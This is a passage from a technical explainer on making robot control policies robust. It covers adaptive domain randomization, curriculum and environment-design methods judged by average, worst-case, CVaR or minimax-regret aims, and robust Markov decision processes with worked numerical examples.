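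A training program can also keep the ranges fixed and change how often it draws each world within them. Mehta and colleagues use a simulated lunar lander to illustrate why this might help. Its engine strength varies from 8 to 20, and weaker engines make landing harder. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained evenly on all strengths.

Usually nobody knows in advance which worlds are difficult. *Active Domain Randomization* therefore looks for worlds where the policy behaves differently from how it behaves in a reference world, normally the simulator's default:

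1. A group of 10 or 15 small networks, the samplers, proposes parameter values.
2. The policy runs in each proposed world and in the reference world.
3. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the recorded movements which kind of world a run came from.
4. Each sampler earns a higher reward the more confidently the discriminator recognizes its world as different. An extra term in the update keeps the samplers from all proposing the same world.
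5. The policy trains on the proposed worlds.

As the policy improves in a proposed world, its movements there look more like those in the reference world, so the samplers' reward falls and they start proposing other worlds. In the lunar lander, they sampled engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and finally on weak ones.

Mehta and colleagues also tested the method on a small real arm that reached for targets or pushed a puck. They ran five policies per method, with 25 goals each. Between tests, they changed the motor torque or the friction. Active sampling did about as well as uniform sampling or better, and its results varied less.

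The engineer still has to set the outer ranges. When Mehta and colleagues let the engine strength go down to 6, the samplers concentrated on engines too weak to land safely, and the policy learned useless behaviour. The samplers are rewarded for finding environments where movements differ from those in the reference environment, which happens in impossible environments as well as usefully difficult ones. The lopsided sampling at least revealed the bad range before any test on hardware.

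### Widening the distribution while the policy still succeeds

*DORAEMON*, the method of Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, avoids this problem by requiring a minimum success rate. The designer defines what counts as success, such as pushing a box to within 3 cm of its target. Training then looks for the broadest distribution $p_\phi$ on which the policy succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(p_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta,\phi) \ge \alpha.$$

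Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the distribution, $G$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ succeeds in a world drawn from it, and $\alpha$ is the required success rate, which the team set to 50%. Another constraint limits how much the distribution can change in one update.

The program has to predict the success rate under a new distribution before using it. It does so by reweighting $K$ episodes from training, so no separate tests are needed:

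$$\hat G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{p_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{episode } k \text{ succeeded}].$$

For example, suppose that 60 of the last 100 episodes took place in worlds near the centre, and 54 of them succeeded. The other 40 took place in outer worlds, and 12 of them succeeded. A candidate distribution draws central worlds 40% of the time and outer worlds 60%. Each central success then counts $40/60$ and each outer success $60/40$, so the predicted success rate is $(36 + 18)/100 = 54\%$, and the program can accept the change. With a 30% to 70% split, the predicted rate would be 48%, and the program would reject the change.

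If the success rate has dropped below $\alpha$, the program searches for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often, even if that distribution is narrower. It starts widening the distribution again once the rate has recovered.

DORAEMON learns about all the parameters from every episode, while automatic domain randomization tests one boundary at a time. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues compared the methods on a real robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass. They randomized 17 parameters and ran 30 real trials per method.

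| Method | Success in simulation, over the widest ranges | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 13% |
| Widest ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR, which aims for good average performance over a fixed reference range | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

Starting with the widest ranges was worse than not randomizing at all, and none of the ten policies trained that way learned anything useful. DORAEMON's lead over automatic domain randomization is about 2.8 standard errors if the trials are independent, but its lead over LSDR is only four successes out of 30. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues think automatic domain randomization did badly because its ranges grew too slowly, so longer training, like the months OpenAI spent training its best policies, might have reduced the gap.

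A success threshold also does not prevent performance from falling to that level. In tests with a simulated hopping robot, DORAEMON achieved broader ranges, but the median return fell roughly to whatever threshold the team had set. After a setback, the program can also return to an easy set of worlds and lose its ability to handle the harder ones.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

The methods described so far widen or search the ranges using only the simulator, so they don't show which of the worlds a policy can handle resemble the real one. A few recordings from the robot can help. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt et al., 2022) divides the methods that use them into two groups. Online methods collect new data with each policy they train, while offline methods use a fixed set of recordings.

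**SimOpt** is an online method. It trains a policy on the current parameter distribution, then runs it on the robot and in simulated worlds with many different parameter values. It shifts the distribution by a limited amount towards the values that best reproduce the real movements, and trains again.

**BayRn** is also online, but it chooses the ends of the ranges to maximize the real robot's return rather than to match movements. A statistical model predicts the return for untried ranges, and Bayesian optimization uses those predictions to choose which ranges to train and test with next. This directly optimizes what the engineer wants, but each evaluation requires a newly trained policy and a way to measure reward on the real robot.

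Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, optimized the same objective with a simpler search, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Average performance rose by 102% for a simulated hopper and 80% for a walker, compared with a default distribution. Nobody had tuned that default, so the gains don't show that the search beats careful tuning by hand.

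BayesSim (Ramos, Possas and Fox, 2019) runs the simulator with many random parameter values, then trains a network to estimate how probable each set of values is from a recorded movement. Given a recording from the real world, the network returns a distribution that can have several peaks, which is useful when different combinations of mass and friction explain the same movement.

**DROPO** fits the distribution of simulator parameters offline, using existing data such as human demonstrations or recordings of older policies. For each recorded step, it sets the simulator to the recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares the simulated next state with the real one. It chooses the mean and spread of the distribution that make the recorded next states most likely. Resetting the simulator at every step keeps errors from building up, but it requires sensors that measure the complete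 state.

The benchmark compares SimOpt, BayRn, DROPO and another offline method, DROID, which replays demonstrations in the simulator. It uses four simulated robots and a second simulation in place of the real world. In some tests the recordings contain noise, and in others some parameters are set 20% too low and the methods can't correct them.

Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues found that online methods depend on the quality of their current policy. If a robot arm never touches the object, for example, the recording contains no information about the object's mass or friction, so the next distribution may be no better. A bad intermediate policy can also damage the robot.

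Offline methods can fail when they replay a long series of recorded commands without correction. A small early error puts the simulated robot in a different position, and the later commands no longer suit that position. The recorded and simulated movements then differ even if the parameters are nearly right. Offline methods also can't learn about anything the recordings don't show.

### Language models and deliberate measurement

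Language models can take over some of the guesswork in setting ranges by hand. In DrEureka, a 2024 system by Ma, Liang and colleagues, a program first trains a policy without randomization and tests how far each parameter can change before that policy fails. A language model receives these limits and proposes ranges within them, using what it learned about physics from text. The team trained policies on several proposals and compared them on a real four-legged robot. The proposals still need hardware tests because the limits show only what the policy can tolerate, not the parameter's real value.

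SPI-Active, a 2025 method for legged robots, collects more informative data for estimating the robot's physical parameters. Sobanbabu and colleagues run many simulated copies of the robot with different parameters and keep the values that best predict the real robot's recorded movements. They then choose new walking commands that should reveal the most about the remaining unknowns, as measured by the Fisher information. For example, if the robot's mass distribution is uncertain, a sharp turn may be more informative than walking straight ahead. The method requires a policy that can already carry out those commands without the robot falling.

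## Should the policy aim at the average world, the worst world or the smallest regret?

After choosing the ranges of worlds to train on, the designer must still decide how to weigh a gain in one world against a loss in another. Maximizing the average reward makes sense when the designer can justify the probabilities assigned to the worlds and the reward reflects how bad a failure is. Maximizing the worst-case reward needs no probabilities, but a world where every policy does badly can hide differences between policies in the other worlds. Minimizing the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from what a specialist could achieve in each world, avoids that problem, but the specialist's performance is difficult to estimate.

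### Three floors, three choices

Suppose a walking robot may have to cross ice, wood or rubber, and the designers must choose one of three policies.

| Policy | Ice | Wood | Rubber | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each floor | 40 | 100 | 110 | | | |
| A | 0 | 100 | 105 | 68.3 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 80 | 88 | 64.3 | 25 | 22 |

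In the earlier gait example, the moderate stride had both the best average and the smallest regret. Here each aim leads to a different policy. A has the best average because it is nearly perfect on wood and rubber, although it makes no progress on ice. B has the best worst case, but on rubber it scores less than half as much as the specialist. C has the smallest regret because it is within 22 points of the specialist on every floor, although it is never the best of the three.

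### What each aim assumes

The averages in the table treat the floors as equally likely. If ice becomes more likely and the other floors split the remaining probability evenly, A has the best average until the probability of ice reaches about 43%, C from there to about 69%, and B above that. Equal probabilities also depend on how the designers list the floors. If they list two kinds of rubber separately, the probability of ice falls from a third to a quarter, although the real floors haven't changed.

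*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects these aims to older rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Sampling worlds uniformly follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximizing performance in the worst world follows Wald, and minimizing the largest regret follows Savage.

They also give an example in which maximizing the average return leads to a bad choice. There are five worlds, and a return of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 in every world. Five others each fail in a different world, earning 0 there and 100 in the other four. With equal probabilities, the reliable policy averages 75 and the others 80. Changing the probabilities doesn't help, because at least one of the other five always averages 80 or more. But this is partly a problem with the reward.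 If failure wrecks the robot, the designers could score it as −100 instead of 0. With equal probabilities, the other policies would then average 60, and the reliable one would have the highest average.

Worst-case training can instead fail when no policy does well in one of the worlds. If we add a floor of deep mud on which every policy earns 0, then A, B and C all have a worst case of 0, so we can't use it to choose between them. Small differences in such a world can even decide the choice. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 in both of two worlds, while another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule favors the policy that never succeeds, because its worst score is one point higher.

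The mud adds no regret because the specialist earns nothing there either, so C remains the choice. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimizing the largest regret produces a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. First, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread among successes or among failures. Second, a single policy must be able to succeed in every solvable world. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails in a solvable world has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimizing the largest regret rules it out.

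However, a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose engineers discover a gait that earns 150 on rubber and nothing on ice or wood. The regrets on rubber rise to 45 for A, 100 for B and 62 for C, so A now has the smallest maximum regret. Nobody would choose the new gait, because its own maximum regret is 100, but its discovery changes the choice among A, B and C even though they earn the same as before.

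### Averaging over the worst fraction

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of worlds:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,J(\pi,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\pi,\xi) \le q_\varepsilon(\pi)\,\big],$$

where $q_\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of worlds from the rest. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and a very small $\varepsilon$ approaches the worst case. With three equally likely floors, the average over the worst two thirds is 50 for A, 45 for B and 52.5 for C, so this aim also chooses C. CVaR still needs probabilities, but a very rare hopeless world can't dominate it, because that world makes up only a small part of the worst fraction.

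Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this into a training method with a small change to the usual loop:

1. The program draws 240 worlds and runs one episode in each.
2. It finds the return that separates the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of these episodes from the rest.
3. It updates the policy using only the episodes at or below that return, which is 24 episodes when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

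Training on the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, probably because the policy saw too few good episodes to learn from. The first 100 updates therefore used all episodes, and the next 100 used only the worst ones. The method is also approximate, because one episode per world isn't enough to distinguish a difficult world from an unlucky start.

The team tested the policies on a simulated one-legged hopper, varying its torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table shows percentiles of the returns over a grid of test worlds. For example, a tenth of the returns are below the 10th percentile.

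| Training | Mean | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world with average parameters | 1710 | 1323 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 3224 | 3461 | 1354 | 1198 |
| Worst 50% | 3122 | 3430 | 1196 | 984 |
| Worst 20% | 3097 | 3362 | 1833 | 1527 |
| Worst 10% | 3063 | 3286 | 2848 | 1618 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 2939 | 2633 | 1662 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by only 5% compared with training on all episodes, and more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% instead lowered the mean further and barely raised the return at the 5th percentile. Randomization itself produced the largest gain in the mean, from 1710 to 3224. Differences of a couple of hundred points may be noise, since training on the worst 50% did worse in the difficult worlds than training on all episodes.

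Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed and the other three parameters varied. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training also varied the mass.

Discarding 90% of the episodes wastes a lot of simulation. *Return Capping* (2025) instead keeps every episode and limits how much a high return can count. It reports consistently better results than earlier CVaR methods in several environments.

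### Designing worlds with high regret

To train for minimax regret, a program needs to find worlds where the policy falls far short of the specialist. Training a specialist for every candidate world would be too expensive. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, instead trains one rival policy, the *antagonist*, alongside the policy that the designers want, the *protagonist*. An adversary designs the worlds:

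1. The adversary sets the simulator's free parameters. In the main experiment it builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at the same maze.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary to raise this estimate. The antagonist learns to do well and the protagonist to catch up.

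An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures can wall off the goal. In PAIRED, this gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist fails too and the difference between the two agents' returns is zero.

The adversary's reward also favors easy mazes at first. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps, with a limit of $T$, gets a reward of $1 - 0.9\,M/T$. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails. The adversary's reward is then 0.93 if the antagonist needs 20 steps, but only 0.28 if it needs 200. The best maze for the adversary is therefore the easiest one that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

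Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes its largest regret if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof also requires that the adversary and antagonist play the best joint response to the protagonist. Training is not guaranteed to meet these conditions. A weak antagonist is also a problem, because a maze that both policies fail counts as zero regret even if a specialist could solve it.

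The team tested the policies on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED policies solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Policies trained for the worst case solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies trained with domain randomization solved neither. Random walls rarely form long corridors, so randomization gave little practice at following them.

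### Replaying and editing worlds

Later methods mostly replaced the learned designer with a store of worlds, usually called *levels*. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) scores each world by how much the policy could still learn from it and replays high-scoring worlds more often. Because scores become outdated as the policy changes, it also favours worlds it hasn't used for a long time.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected replay to minimax regret by changing which episodes the policy trains on. The program still runs the policy in new random worlds to score them, but trains it only on worlds replayed from the store. If the scores are true regrets, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium is as small as possible. Training on the random worlds as well would pull the policy towards doing well on average.

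ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to high-scoring worlds, such as moving a few walls, and keeps the edited versions that also score highly. This can turn simple worlds into complex ones without a trained designer. The method needs only one desktop graphics card.

### Do the scores measure regret?

These methods don't know the specialist's return, so they use substitutes. One common score, called maximum Monte Carlo, compares the highest return the policy has ever achieved in a world, $R_{\max}$, with what its value network predicts:

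$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

Another, positive value loss, measures how much better episodes turn out than the value network predicted. Both scores depend on the value network's accuracy.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the scores in a simulator of a wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. The team chose 2,500 worlds in which a trained policy's success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In this task, regret in a solvable world is roughly the failure rate, so a good score should fall as success rises. Instead, the maximum Monte Carlo score rose slightly with success. The team suspects that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

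They proposed a simpler score called *learnability*. If the policy succeeds in a fraction $p$ of attempts, its learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a success to learn from and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The table shows averages over training for the worlds each method had stored.

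| Method and score | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The older methods therefore trained mostly on worlds the policy had already mastered. The new method, *Sampling for learnability*, regularly runs the policy on thousands of random worlds and keeps those with the highest learnability. By default, half of the training worlds come from this selection and half are new random ones.

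To compare the resulting policies, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable worlds and measured each policy's success on the fraction of worlds where it did worst, which is CVaR applied to success rates. In the navigation task with one robot, all methods had similar average success, but sampling for learnability did better in the difficult worlds, as it did in a standard maze task. Heavier tuning can't explain its lead, because the team used 60 tuning runs for it, 90 for replay and 270 for ACCEL.

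These results count against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. When the team scored worlds by their true failure rate and included only solvable ones, the policy did as well as with learnability. When they included unsolvable worlds, the same score worked poorly because it favoured those worlds. Learnability avoids unsolvable worlds automatically, but it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the outcome. It also needs a fast simulator for the extra runs.

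### When the largest regret can't shrink

Training on regret can go wrong even when the regret estimates are perfect. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at either the left or right end. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong end. A policy specialized for one goal position gets 1, while a policy that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains.

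The maximum reward in the set's ordinary mazes is 0.9, so even a policy that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9 there. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore chooses only T-mazes, and the policy can minimize its largest regret without learning to solve ordinary mazes. A single unwinnable guess undermines the smallest-regret aim in much the same way that a hopeless world undermines the worst-case aim.

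The team showed the effect with a game of 64 levers, in which pulling the one correct lever gives a reward of 1 and pulling any other gives -1. The policy is shown the correct lever in some worlds but not in others, where the rewards are ten times larger. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while the largest possible regret when it is visible is 2. Replay with exact regret trained the policy almost entirely on the worlds with hidden answers, and the policy failed even when it was shown the correct lever.

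*ReMiDi*, the team's remedy, applies the minimax regret rule repeatedly. It first trains on the worlds with the largest regret. Then it fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those worlds, and minimizes the largest regret over the worlds that the policy can tell apart from them. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, later rounds never increase the overall largest regret. In the lever game, ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. It also did better than replay on four simulated walking robots. On a four-legged robot, for example, it earned an average return of 257, compared with −50 for replay.

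The team designed these tests to have regret that training can't remove, and they note that such regret had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates partly hide it, so the problem could become more common as estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations could occur in which worlds, which is rarely practical for a robot. Learnability doesn't solve the problem either, because a policy that guesses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives those mazes the highest possible learnability score.

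### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers haven't settled on one score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability because of the evidence against the usual regret estimates. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead propose better estimates of regret, and *SPADE* (2026) uses a regret signal based on hints.

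*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to policies that learn the wrong goal. For example, if the exit is nearly always in the same corner during training, a policy may learn to go to that corner instead of the exit. Worlds where the exit is elsewhere are rare, so they hardly affect the average, but the policy's regret in them can be large.

Plain randomization is still a strong baseline. Rutherford and colleagues found that the latest replay and editing methods did no better than randomization when several robots had to navigate together, although selecting worlds by learnability did do better. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares PAIRED, replay, ACCEL and learnability with several forms of randomization on four-legged robots. As its title suggests, a method that selects worlds may do well simply because it starts with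 easy ones, which a designer can arrange without estimating regret.

Selecting worlds also has a drawback that fixed randomization avoids. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the policy's behaviour affects which worlds come next, and those worlds then change the policy, so the training data keep shifting. Selecting worlds can also teach the policy the wrong probabilities. Suppose that in reality the goal in the T-maze is on the left 90% of the time. Minimizing the largest regret still means guessing each side equally often, which succeeds half the time. A policy trained for the average would always go left and succeed 90% of the time.

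## How is the best policy for the worst case computed?

For a problem with a limited number of states and actions, engineers can compute the policy with the best worst case by slightly changing the standard method for ordinary MDPs. This works if the transition probabilities in each state can take their worst values regardless of those in other states. That assumption makes the answer pessimistic, because in reality one cause, such as a slippery floor, affects many states at once. No fast general method is known for problems where the assumption doesn't hold.

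### A decision problem with an adversary

A *robust MDP* has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models where an ordinary MDP has one model. Each member $P$ of the set gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of every next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The rewards are known, and the aim is

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

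We can read the formula as a game in which the designers choose a policy, and then an imaginary adversary who knows the policy chooses the model in $\mathcal{P}$ where that policy has the lowest return.

Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), most early versions put linear limits on the transition probabilities, which made the computation slow and the policies too cautious. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, to sets of transition probabilities based on statistical estimates. Their formulation is still the usual one. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications in medical decisions, hospital operations, production planning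 and energy systems.

### Fast or slow walking

Suppose a robot can take each step fast or slowly. A fall ends all reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot always walks at the same pace, with reward $r$ per step and chance $f$ of falling, its expected return $v$ satisfies $v = r + 0.9(1-f)v$, so

$$v = \frac{r}{1 - 0.9(1-f)}.$$

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 2 | 1 |
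| Chance of falling per step, nominal | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of falling per step, at worst | 20% | 2% |
| Return in the nominal world | 13.79 | 9.17 |
| Return in the worst world | 7.14 | 8.47 |

Nominal training chooses fast walking, and the robust choice is slow walking. Slow walking returns 4.62 less in the nominal world and 1.33 more in the worst one. If these were the only two possible worlds, the worst would have to be at least 78% likely for slow walking to have the higher average return. The max-min rule does not use such probabilities.

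### The robust Bellman equation

With many states, the designers can't compare every possible policy. They can instead compute the value $v(s)$ of each state, meaning the best return that a policy can guarantee from there. If the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, these values satisfy the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$v(s) = \max_a\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}}\; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big].$$

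Here $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$. An ordinary Bellman equation has one known distribution and no minimum. For the walking robot, the value after a fall is zero, so the adversary always picks the highest chance of falling. The equation becomes

$$v = \max\{\,2 + 0.72\,v,\;\; 1 + 0.882\,v\,\},$$

and its solution is 8.47, with slow walking as the better action.

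*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by repeating it:

1. Start with any guess for the values, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ that gives the lowest sum.
3. Replace each state's value with the sum for its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change, then choose the best action in each state.

The table shows some rounds for the walking robot.

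| Round | Fast | Slow | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.76 | 3.44 |
| 7 | 6.43 | 6.42 | 6.43 |
| 8 | 6.63 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 20 | 7.77 | 8.07 | 8.07 |
| 50 | 8.09 | 8.47 | 8.47 |

Because the first guess was zero, the value after round $t$ is the best return the robot can guarantee with $t$ steps left. The robot should walk slowly when more than seven steps are left and fast otherwise, because a fall near the end loses little future reward.

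The values always converge, for a simple reason. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 1 in every state. For any fixed action and distribution, the updated values differ by at most 0.9, because the update averages the next states' values and multiplies the result by the discount factor. Taking the minimum over distributions can't increase the largest difference, and neither can taking the maximum over actions. If $T$ stands for one round of updating and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest difference in any state, then

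$$\|Tv - Tw\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|v - w\|_\infty.$$

Now let $w$ be the solution, which the update leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so after $t$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also gives a rule for when to stop. If a round changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the values were already within $\varepsilon$ of the solution. To get within 0.1 in the walking example, we stop when the change is below 0.01, which happens in round 34. The theory guarantees this accuracy after at most 53 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same change in the first round, that maximum would be 761 rounds, so long-term planning needs much more computation.

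The guarantee for the policy is looser. A policy chosen from values with an error of $\varepsilon$ can lose up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.8 here. In this example, though, the policy is already correct from round 8 on.

### Choosing the worst case separately

The method relies on *rectangularity*. An uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair if it contains every combination of the distributions allowed for each pair:

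$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every combination of an allowed $x$ and an allowed $y$. A circle doesn't, because an extreme value of $x$ limits the values $y$ can take.

Rectangularity splits one large search into many small ones. With 100 state-action pairs and ten possible distributions for each, the set contains $10^{100}$ transition models, but step 2 above checks only 1,000 distributions per round.

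For a fixed policy, the adversary's task is an ordinary MDP with the same states. The adversary's actions are the allowed distributions, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the action in one state doesn't restrict the actions available in another. Rectangularity means the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others either. Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that under rectangularity some optimal policy uses neither memory nor randomness.

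A weaker assumption is rectangularity by state. The adversary still chooses separately for each state, but the distributions for different actions in that state can depend on each other. Ou and Bi explain that the adversary must choose these distributions before it sees the robot's action, whereas with rectangularity by pair it chooses after seeing the action.

For example, suppose that fast and slow walking can't both be at their worst at once. An unknown number $x$ between 0 and 1 sets the chance of falling to $0.05 + 0.15x$ for fast steps and $0.02 - 0.01x$ for slow ones. Always walking slowly still guarantees only 8.47, because $x$ could be 0. But if the robot picks its pace at random, with a 1 in 16 chance of a fast step, it guarantees 8.88. At that mixture, raising $x$ adds as much risk from fast steps as it removes from slow ones, so the adversary can't gain by changing $x$.

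The world that most harms the best policy has $x = 0.59$. In that world, fast steps end in a fall 13.9% of the time and slow steps 1.4%, and the two paces have the same value. If the policy were deterministic, the adversary could concentrate on the pace the policy uses. Ho and colleagues note that rectangularity by state typically leads to better policies than rectangularity by pair, for instance when the set comes from data, but that all the best policies may be random.

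### When memory helps in the worst case

If the set is rectangular only by state, the theorem that a policy without memory is good enough also requires the set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Grand-Clément shows why with an example that amounts to a robot choosing between two doors every two steps. One door always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

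With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that knew the right door would earn 4.74. A robot that doesn't know the right door and has no memory can guarantee at most 2.37, by choosing at random every time. If it could remember the result of its first random choice, it could pick the right door from then on and guarantee 4.29.

If we add every world in which the left door gives a reward with some probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$, the best guarantee falls to 2.37 with or without memory, because both doors are equally good when $p = 0.5$ and memory can't help there. Memory still helps in most of these worlds. Adding intermediate worlds to a robust problem can therefore remove the incentive to identify the world, while randomized training would still provide it.

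### How separate choices exaggerate the danger

Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp and then slide a crate across the same floor. Grip helps with the climb and hinders the sliding. If $p$ describes the grip, the climb succeeds with probability $p$ and the sliding with probability $1-p$, and all the designers know is that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of completing both stages is $p(1-p)$, which is lowest at either end of the range:

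$$0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21.$$

A rectangular set lets the adversary choose $p$ again for the second stage. It picks 0.3 for the climb and 0.7 for the sliding, which gives

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09.$$

No real floor is slippery for the climb and grippy for the crate, so this world can't exist. Including it can lead to the wrong choice. If another route succeeds 15% of the time, the rectangular calculation ranks it above the ramp route, which actually succeeds at least 21% of the time. The error also grows with the length of the task. For five such pairs of stages in a row, the rectangular worst-case success rate is about 1/69 of the true one.

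Simulator parameters usually create this problem, because one friction value affects the robot in every state. The set of worlds in domain randomization is therefore not rectangular, and treating it as rectangular adds worlds in which the friction depends on what the robot is doing. The worst case over a rectangular set is also the same whether the adversary keeps its model or changes it over time, a result that Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in a more general form in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The resulting policy is therefore protected against friction that changes over time, which is useful if the floor changes from step to step but unnecessary if it stays the same.

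### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

Describing the real dependencies between states gives a smaller set, but computing the worst case over that set is *NP-hard* in general. This means that a fast method for every such problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems where none is known. The usual reference for this result is Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), though Ou and Bi also credit an earlier proof by Bagnell and co-workers from 2001. As Ho and colleagues summarize the result, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may need both randomness and memory.

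Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and co-workers, in which the robot doesn't even have a choice of actions. Suppose there are ten cities connected by one-way roads. The robot starts in its home city and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road, under two conditions:

- The probabilities of the roads out of each city add up to 1.
- The probabilities of the roads into each city also add up to 1.

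The adversary keeps the robot away from home as much as it can, but the second condition limits the average time between visits to ten steps. Irregular visits with the same average would raise the discounted return, so the worst case is a visit exactly every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is $1/(1 - 0.9^{10}) = 1.535$.

The adversary can reach this number only if the roads allow a round trip that visits each of the ten cities exactly once. Computing the worst-case return therefore determines whether such a trip exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. The second condition makes the calculation hard because it prevents the adversary from choosing each city's probabilities independently. Without it, the set is rectangular and value iteration finds the worst case quickly.

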